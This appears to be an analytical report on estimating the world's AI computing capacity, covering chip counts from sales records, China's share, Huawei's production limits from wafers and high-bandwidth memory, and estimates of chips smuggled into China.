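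The index doesn't measure real output either. It leaves out software, and when Epoch AI checked it against an actual model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput. H100e remains the common unit for now because it needs only one published specification per chip.

### Shares by chips, operations, electricity and spending

Counting chips instead of computing power nearly doubles China's share in Epoch AI's customs-based data, which cover January 2022 to June 2026. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill reported that, in these data, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of their computing power. The average chip that went to China therefore had about half the computing power of the average chip that went elsewhere.

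China's estimated share changes again if capacity is measured by spending or electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 brought in about 13% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue while it was on sale in China. An H20 cost about $12,000 in 2024 and an H100 about $28,000. As a simplified example, suppose customers spent $13 billion on H20s for China and $87 billion on H100s for other countries.

| Measure | H20s in China | H100s elsewhere | China's share |
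|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $13 billion | $87 billion | 13% |
| Number of chips | 1.08 million | 3.11 million | 26% |
| Maximum power of the chips | 0.43 gigawatts | 2.17 gigawatts | 17% |
| 8-bit operations | 0.16 million H100e | 3.11 million H100e | 5% |
| Memory bandwidth (million terabytes per second) | 4.3 | 10.4 | 29% |

China's share of the same chip orders ranges from 5% to 29%, depending on the unit used. Chinese customers were paying about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly three times the going rate, which makes sense only if they wanted the chips for their memory.

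Spending shares can mislead in the other direction when a company designs its own chips. In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e chip bought nearly six times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on H100s and H200s, according to Epoch AI. One reason is that Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers, while the price of H100s and H200s includes Nvidia's profit margin. Because Google is a large American buyer, an estimate based on spending would understate America's share. Spending happens to be a fairly good measure for Huawei's 910B, which Blablová and Rahman found had roughly a third of the H100's speed at roughly a third of the price.

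Electricity is attractive as a measure because a power connection is hard to hide, but estimating a site's computing capacity from its power use requires knowing which chips are inside. According to Blablová and Rahman, a 910C draws about 700 watts to do 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a B300 draws 1,200 watts to do 2,500 trillion. A site full of 910Cs therefore needs about twice as much power as a site full of B300s for the same 16-bit speed, and nearly six times as much at 4 bits. The estimate must also allow for cooling, networking and other equipment, which Epoch AI says roughly doubles the power the chips use.

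## Counting chips from sales records

Most estimates of the world's computing capacity start from revenue, which listed companies have to publish. The estimator takes a company's revenue from AI chips in a quarter, splits it among the chip models on sale, divides each part by that model's average price to get a chip count, and converts the counts to H100e.

### One AMD quarter

AMD reported $4.34 billion of revenue from data-centre products in the third quarter of 2025. This includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips, and AMD only occasionally discloses the split. It said, for example, that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the third quarter of 2025, when AMD had just launched its MI350 series, Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up 40–53% of the revenue, or about $1.7–2.3 billion.

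Epoch AI then divides that money among four models, using launch dates, known orders and remarks on AMD's earnings calls. The chip counts below come from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a January 2026 page with a table covering every chip and quarter. The revenue column is each count times the midpoint of the price range.

| Model | Assumed price | Implied revenue | Chips (90% interval) | H100e |
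|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | $0.57 billion | 46,000 (28,000–67,000) | 60,500 |
| MI325X | $10,000–20,000 | $0.30 billion | 20,000 (8,000–36,000) | 26,100 |
| MI350X | $22,000–25,000 | $0.85 billion | 36,000 (27,000–47,000) | 84,600 |
| MI355X | $25,000–30,000 | $0.34 billion | 12,000 (8,000–17,000) | 31,500 |
| Total | | $2.06 billion | 114,000 | about 203,000 |

For the MI300X, $0.57 billion divided by $12,500 gives about 46,000 chips, each worth 1.32 H100s.

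The split of AMD's revenue among chip models is mostly guesswork, but an error in it would distort the estimated number of chips much more than the estimated computing capacity. A billion dollars buys 80,000 MI300Xs or about 43,000 MI350Xs, which provide 106,000 and 99,000 H100e respectively. A mistake about prices, or about how much of AMD's revenue came from AI chips, would affect both estimates in full.

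### Checking the method on Nvidia

Nvidia's chips are easier to count because it reports its "compute" revenue separately from networking equipment. That revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI subtracts 1–4% for software and cloud services. It also widens its price ranges because some of the revenue comes from complete servers.

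In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures that allowed a rare check on Epoch AI's model. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding sales to China. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each one separately.) The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers, which was 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which was 15% too low. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hoppers or assumed too high a price for Blackwells.

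The match on Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate now depends partly on Huang's figure. In January 2026, You and colleagues fixed a bug that had made the model use higher prices than they intended. The corrected model gave a higher Hopper count than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the total back almost to where it had started. The Blackwell count is a better test, and its 15% error is quite good for a calculation with this many assumptions.

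### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, an American chip company that arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, of which custom chips made up about 65%, or $13 billion. Most of that $13 billion came from Google, whose spending Epoch AI estimates at about $12 billion.

The prices Google pays Broadcom for its TPU chips are secret, so Epoch AI estimates what each chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. A TPU v6e costs about $1,600–1,900 to make, including silicon, memory and packaging. If Broadcom keeps 50–65% of the selling price, Google pays about $3,400–5,000. For the newer v7, Epoch AI's estimate is $12,000, but one chip research firm put the price at $8,000. At $8,000, Google would get 50% more chips for the same money.

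The split among models matters a great deal for Google, unlike for AMD, because a dollar spent on the v6e buys about three times as much computing capacity as a dollar spent on its predecessor, the v5e. In January 2026, after talking to experts, You and colleagues assumed that Google had switched to each new model more quickly than in their earlier estimate. This change, together with lower profit margins for Broadcom, raised their estimate of total TPU capacity by 36%, but their estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

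Epoch AI had even less data on Amazon, which neither sells its Trainium chips nor buys them from a company that reports the revenue. You and colleagues used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s, and so estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2–3 million. Four weeks later, Amazon told investors that it had received just over 1.4 million of the chips.

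The estimate was 1.8 times too high, and the true figure was well outside the range. Epoch AI now thinks the two sites had about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total, so both the count and the guess about its share were wrong. Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's figure.

### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the first total at more than 15 million H100e. By July, after adding the rest of 2025 and revising the Google and Amazon figures, Epoch AI had raised the total to about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. More than half of that capacity was sold in 2025.

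The 20 million is a round number, and Epoch AI's intervals apply to individual chips and quarters. The intervals for Nvidia's leading chips, which matter most, are about 15–20% either way. If every line in the table were wrong in the same direction, the total would be between about 17 and 23 million. This is pessimistic, but a wrong price assumption affects many quarters at once, so the errors won't cancel as much as independent ones would. The range also doesn't account for mistakes like the one about Trainium.

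Epoch AI's latest update, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026), reports that the 8-bit capacity of all chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The January table, corrected for Trainium, adds up to about 12 million H100e by mid-2025. Multiplying by 2.6 gives about 32 million H100e in mid-2026, or 26–38 million with the same margin of error.

Extrapolating from the growth in quarterly sales gives a similar estimate. Sales double every nine months, or grow about 2.5 times a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Applying that rate to the first half of 2025 gives nearly 14 million H100e for the first half of 2026, and a total of about 34 million.

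### What the total leaves out

The total covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI thinks all other designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. The total leaves out Meta, which has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably much weaker than an H100. It also leaves out Microsoft's chip, start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and Intel, which missed a 2024 sales target of just $500 million. Leaving out several Chinese designers, including Alibaba and Baidu, makes China's share look slightly too low.

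Epoch AI's table also puts a limit on the error from ignoring retired chips. Chips sold before 2024 total about 1.6 million H100e, so even if all of them had stopped working, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%.

The delay between delivery and use is harder to correct, because the count includes different companies' chips at different stages. Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs enter the total when the supplier delivers them. Amazon said its 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running.

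### Assigning chips to owners

Nvidia doesn't name its largest customers in its accounts, but it says that the hyperscalers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia have estimated how that half is split among them. Epoch AI uses their figures to estimate that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. For 2025 it adjusts the shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' own capital spending, which raises Meta's share to about 13%.

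Large buyers pay perhaps 5–10% less per chip, so a hyperscaler's share of chip revenue understates its share of chips. If hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10% discount, they pay 90% of the full price while the average price is 95%. Their share of chips is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06 times their share of revenue.

Epoch AI uses power figures to estimate how many chips the cloud company CoreWeave has. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or about 1,470 watts per GPU including the rest of the server. Epoch AI divides CoreWeave's later power figures by this number to estimate its chip count. To check the result, Epoch AI calculated that the fleet should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

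TPUs and Trainiums are easy to assign, because Google and Amazon kept all of theirs through 2025. About a quarter of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has no named owner. Much of it probably belongs to smaller cloud companies, and some to projects backed by governments outside the United States.

### The 5% figure for China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had been falling, and each of the largest American hyperscalers owned more. Measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, the Chinese companies owned about 710,000 from Huawei, 400,000 from Nvidia and 20,000 from AMD.

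The figure is a reasonable estimate of the chips that Chinese companies got through official channels. It doesn't count chips rented abroad or smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks could plausibly exceed the official Nvidia purchases. It also leaves out chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei, Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and Huawei chips sold before 2024. Counting all of these would raise the share. However, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, which would make the estimate too high if some went unsold.

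### China's legal purchases, chip by chip

ChinaTalk added up China's legal purchases of foreign chips in April 2026, mostly from Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Number | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | Assumed Chinese share of a chip sold worldwide |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 582 | Assumed Chinese share of a chip sold worldwide |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 | China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2022–23 |
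| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2022–23 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | China's share of Nvidia's revenue, and H20 sales of $4.6 billion in one quarter |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 | AMD's disclosure of $390 million in sales to China in 2025 |
| Total | 1,966,141 | 462,724 | |

The figures look exact because they are sums of unrounded estimates. The MI308X calculation is the simplest. Dividing $390 million by an assumed price of $12,000 gives 32,500 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 963,000 H20s shipped in 2024 is close to the analysts' estimates of about 1 million that Reuters reported. Nvidia sold about $500 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China in 2025. At about $12,000 each, that is roughly 40,000 chips, or 3% of the total.

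The A100 estimate is the weakest because Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere, so Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought 10–20% of them before the October 2022 controls. Its table lists about 590,000 A100s for the first nine months of 2022, which implies 59,000–118,000 for China. ChinaTalk's figure is higher because it includes sales from the chip's release in 2020, before Epoch AI's data begin. Those earlier sales account for most of the difference between ChinaTalk's total and Epoch AI's 400,000 H100e, and AMD's chips account for the rest.

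ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 395,000–570,000 H100e. It attributes the width mainly to the A100s, but these come to only 62,000 H100e. Removing all of them would still leave 400,000, which is above the interval's low end, so prices must matter too. Adding up the low and high ends of Epoch AI's quarterly intervals for the H20 gives 1.2 to 1.9 million chips, a difference of about 106,000 H100e.

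Legal purchases have probably not grown much since then. The roughly 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received on the mainland by August 2026 would add only about 4% to the total.

### The count of 2.2 million Nvidia chips

Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* repeats a much larger count from the Chinese news site Guancha, which reported that Chinese customers acquired about 4 million AI chips in 2025 alone, including 2.2 million from Nvidia. The legal purchases in ChinaTalk's table, which goes back to 2020, total less than 2 million.

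| Designer | Guancha's count for 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 533,000 | 4.1 |
| AMD | 160,000 | 32,500 | 4.9 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 800,000 | 1.0 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 |

The two sources agree on the two Chinese companies but differ by a factor of four or five on the two American ones. Careless counting would probably have caused errors for all four companies, so the discrepancy more likely comes from something specific to American chips.

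Legal H20 sales can't account for the gap. Selling 2.2 million H20s at about $11,400 each would have brought Nvidia $25 billion. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them in the quarter when the licence requirement took effect, and very few after that.

Smuggled chips can't account for the whole gap either. If the missing 1.7 million were Blackwells at about $37,000 each, they would have cost around $62 billion, more than half of Nvidia's compute revenue from February to October 2025. Smugglers could not have diverted that much without causing a very large shortfall in sales to everyone else.

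A looser definition of "AI chip" is probably the main reason. Epoch AI leaves out gaming and workstation cards, and it treats sales of Nvidia's lower-grade data-centre chips, such as the L40, as zero. Companies can run small AI models on all of these. Smuggled chips could explain part of the rest, as could chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad, if Guancha counted those. Tom's Hardware gives no breakdown by chip model, so the proportions are unknown.

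Other analysts also give foreign chips a larger share of the Chinese market than Epoch AI's figures imply. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had 40% of that market in 2025. If that is a share of units, and the other companies sold the 1.8 million chips that Guancha reported, Nvidia sold about 1.2 million, more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

How much the extra chips raise China's share of computing capacity depends on which models they were. If all 1.7 million were no faster than an H20, they would add at most 250,000 H100e, a little over 1% of the world total at the end of 2025. If 300,000 of them were Blackwells, those alone would add about 750,000 H100e, or nearly 4%.

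## Chips made in China

Huawei, China's largest chip designer, isn't publicly traded and publishes no count of its AI chips, so estimating its chip numbers from revenue, as analysts do for Nvidia, works badly. Analysts instead estimate how many chips could be made from the available silicon and memory, then compare the result with prices, orders and industry leaks.

### From wafers to finished chips

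A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and cuts it into pieces called dies. Some dies have defects and are useless. A packaging plant then mounts the good dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and spoils some more chips in the process.

Each Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI. About 80 of these fit on a wafer, allowing for waste at the round edge. Huawei's manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, doesn't publish its yield (the share of dies that work). Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a market commentary, cites a CNAS estimate of 26% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, against 90% at TSMC. Epoch AI assumes that packaging succeeds 80% of the time. If SMIC gave 10,000 wafers a month to the 910C, a year's output would be:

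- 10,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies = 9.6 million dies
- 9.6 million × 26% = 2.5 million working dies
- 2.5 million ÷ 2 dies per chip = 1.25 million chips before packaging
- 1.25 million × 80% = 1 million finished chips

At TSMC's yield, the same wafers would give about 3.5 million chips.

Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a factory with a 70% yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would get only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die. This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C. Its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each. If the 910C's dies have a yield of 26%, the smaller ones should have a yield of about 44%, and 143 of them fit on a wafer. Each wafer then gives 64 working dies, compared with 21 for the 910C. Although the 950 has only two-thirds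 of the 910C's speed, Huawei gets about twice as much computing capacity from each wafer.

AI chips also compete with smartphone chips for SMIC's wafers. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said China makes over 50 million smartphone chips a year. At the size and yield in Epoch AI's example, those would take about 13,000 wafers a month, more than the million 910Cs would.

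Even SMIC's total capacity is uncertain. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, and called that conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to reach 100,000 through a fivefold increase, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with three months at TSMC. At that rate, wafers started after April don't become chips until the next year.

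### Why memory sets the total

A finished chip needs all its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many can be made. A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks. Making the million chips in the example would take ten million stacks, allowing for packaging losses. With only two million stacks, Huawei could finish 200,000 chips and would store the remaining dies. More wafers or a better yield from them wouldn't increase the number of finished chips.

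Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce two million HBM stacks in 2026, which they thought was enough for 250,000–300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million that year if memory were no limit. They also pointed out that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax its HBM controls, but not for more access to TSMC or to chip-printing machines.

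Prices since then support them. According to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report from September 2026, Huawei had raised the quoted price of its upcoming 950DT chip by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere.

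CXMT has plenty of ordinary memory capacity but has difficulty stacking and connecting memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In late October it was preparing limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, with a yield of only 20–30%, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The market leader, SK Hynix, gets about 70%. As of November, no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

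### Foreign dies and foreign memory

Many of the Ascend chips in analysts' counts were designed in China but contain dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

Based on Patel and colleagues' count of finished chips, Huawei used about 2 million dies in 2024 and 2025, or 2.5 million including packaging losses. The dies from TSMC could therefore have been enough for every Ascend chip made in those two years. SMIC was also producing dies, so Huawei probably used both, but the number of finished chips is very weak evidence of how much SMIC can produce.

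Most of the memory came from Samsung. The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in total, and that all suppliers together shipped 13 million. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if Huawei got every stack and spoiled none.

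Epoch AI makes the same calculation with losses, to estimate what was left at the start of 2026:

| Step | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes | 208 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 166 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with packaging losses | 122 |
| Left over | 45 |

The remainder is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, but this estimate depends on Huawei's assumed share of the stacks. If Huawei got 90%, the remainder would be enough for about 410,000.

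Smuggled memory is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China, treated their unusually high revenue as coming from smuggling, and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. That much memory would let Huawei make about 150,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed by September 2025.

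### The counts for 2024 and 2025

You et al. compared estimates of Huawei's output published by SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Bloomberg, the Financial Times, the Chinese technology site 36kr and the US Commerce Department. The last column below gives the 2025 figures in H100e, using the middle of You et al.'s speed ranges (0.34 for a 910B and 0.78 for a 910C).

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 in H100e |
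|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | 507,000, mostly 910Bs | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 910Bs | 350,000 of each | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 910Cs | 230,000 |
| 36kr | 400,000 910Bs | | |
| Financial Times | 200,000 910Bs | | |
| Commerce Department | | 200,000 Ascends of all kinds | 70,000–160,000 |
| You and colleagues | 450,000 | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs | 530,000 |

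You and colleagues followed SemiAnalysis for 2025 because its work is much more detailed than the one-line figures that news outlets attribute to other analysts. Their 90% interval is 450,000–620,000 H100e, which excludes Bernstein's figure. Bernstein's total is only 100,000 chips lower, but half of its chips are the slower 910Bs. The mix of chips also explains why Huawei's estimated capacity nearly tripled, from 180,000 H100e in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025, while its chip count rose by less than 80%.

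The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips can't be a full count. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. That would be $37,500 per chip for 200,000 chips, but a 910C board sold for about 90,000 yuan ($13,000) at the time. For 800,000 chips it would be about $9,400 each, which is reasonable for a mix of 910Cs and cheaper 910Bs at bulk prices. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap* (Baptista and Pan) cites figures from the market research firm IDC that put Huawei above 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025 alone.

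You et al. suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. That count would be close to zero, because Chinese companies were making hardly any HBM in 2025. The department's number makes more sense as a count of chips with SMIC dies, wherever their memory was made. At the yields used above, 200,000 910Cs would take only about 2,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. The department gave the number in June as a forecast, and McGuire told ChinaTalk that the government probably had good reason for it.

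### The other Chinese designers

In its April 2026 count, ChinaTalk added nine smaller designers to Huawei.

| Designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 700,800 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
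| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | about 904,000 |

The smaller designers made nearly as many chips as Huawei but account for less than a quarter of the total capacity, because their average chip is worth about 0.17 of an H100. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 560,000–1,100,000 H100e, a range it attributes mostly to uncertainty about how to rate the chips, especially Huawei's. It considers this total more reliable than its figures for smuggled and rented chips because companies report their own sales. That argument is weaker for Huawei, which makes up 77% of the total, because its numbers come from outside analysts.

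The table also covers different periods for different companies. The Huawei figures run to the end of 2025, but those for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around the middle of that year. Two designers with at least 10,000 chips each, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, are missing because ChinaTalk couldn't find specifications for their products. The smaller companies are also growing quickly. IDC's market shares for the first half of 2026 imply about 140,000 chips from T-Head and 100,000 from Cambricon.

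### Could output reach millions?

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity for Huawei, and that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of dies. (They write that this is per month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million 910C dies before defects, so they must mean per year.) Their figure of more than 5 million 910Cs for 2026 is harder to reach. It would take 50,000 wafers a month at a 26% yield, which is most of the 60,000 they expected SMIC to have, or 26,000 at a 50% yield. But they expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM.

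*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Huawei's and Nvidia's output by total processing performance.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
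| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case the share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. SemiAnalysis's published figure for 2025 was 805,000 chips, although McGuire says it expected only 200,000–300,000 and describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate. The lower range resembles SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 using only CXMT's memory. McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 is therefore close to what You et al. think happened, and his 5% is the better figure for that year.

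Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips would have the capacity of 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's capacity, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the forecast's intervals. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

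McGuire and Epoch AI both conclude that Huawei is falling further behind, but for different reasons. In McGuire's forecast, Huawei doubles its production every year, but its share still falls because Nvidia's chips improve so quickly. His measure also fully counts Nvidia's fast 4-bit modes. In Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei's share falls from 4% in 2026 to 1% in 2028, mostly because Huawei uses up its foreign memory and the 2028 figure leaves out chips with cheaper kinds of memory. If only Ascend chips with Chinese HBM are counted in both years, Huawei's share rises from about 0.5% to 1%. Measured by memory bandwidth, that share rises from 1.4% to 3.2%. So Huawei could be falling behind overall while China's HBM supply chain catches up from a very low base.

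SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses this forecast, treating the figures as year-end rates and allowing five months from wafer to finished chip. These two assumptions cut its estimate of the number of Ascend chips made with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even under assumptions that favour it. If smugglers brought Huawei ten times as much HBM as China could supply it in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. Under very optimistic assumptions about the growth of Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100e in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

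### Output in 2026

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to the IDC data that Baptista and Pan report. That is about twice as many as Patel and colleagues thought CXMT's memory could support in the whole year. They had assumed that the stockpile of foreign memory would be gone, and had dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei seems to have used both.

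Epoch AI's forecast for the year shows where the chips come from. Each H100e figure here is a model's chip count multiplied by its rated speed.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, probably slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
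| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei says the 950PR has HBM of its own design. Epoch AI doubts this, because the chip has half the 910C's memory bandwidth and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the dies to be HBM. Slower memory matters less for reading a user's request than for writing the answer, and Huawei sells the chip for reading. Tom's Hardware says DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April and adapted to Ascend chips, led China's cloud companies to bring forward their orders for the 950PR. By September Huawei admitted it couldn't meet demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

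To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of the year, 60% more than in the first. Some increase is likely, because full-scale 950PR shipments were due to begin then. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful part. In late October, CXMT was only about to begin limited HBM3E production, and Tom's Hardware found no confirmed output at XMC, the smaller company that Epoch AI expected to contribute.

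Huawei's sales forecast also suggests a lower number. Early in the year, the company expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, based on orders in hand. At the prices of the time, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion, which exceeds the forecast before counting any 950DTs. Without the chips that depend on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI's total falls to about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e, which is 3.3% of its estimate for Nvidia.

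## Chips smuggled into China

Analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips in two indirect ways. One is to add up the chips in known smuggling cases and scale up the total to account for undetected cases. The other relies on advertising. Many sellers of banned chips advertise to find customers, so analysts can estimate the number of sellers and multiply it by what a typical one sells.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) retells a case that shows why smuggled chips are hard to count. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the servers in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The servers went to China some weeks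 later.

### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses both methods to estimate the number of chips physically smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its count of diverted chips starts from 12 cases in indictments and news reports.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
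| Nine smaller cases | 19,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 159,000 | 280,000 |

Two cases make up 90% of the computing capacity. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that was passing servers on to China. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from the British research institute BISI, US authorities arrested a Supermicro co-founder and two colleagues in March 2026, and the alleged scheme used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. In the indictment, prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

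The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 are. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them went to China.

Later evidence supports the Aperia figure. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore has brought charges over 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia International. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about 7,300 chips.

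### The detection rate

Epoch AI makes two more adjustments, assuming that about 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate (90% interval 61–94%) and that journalists and investigators have detected about 25% of all diversion (10–80%, although a footnote gives 10–60%). It bases the 25% largely on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like fraud than like the drug trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

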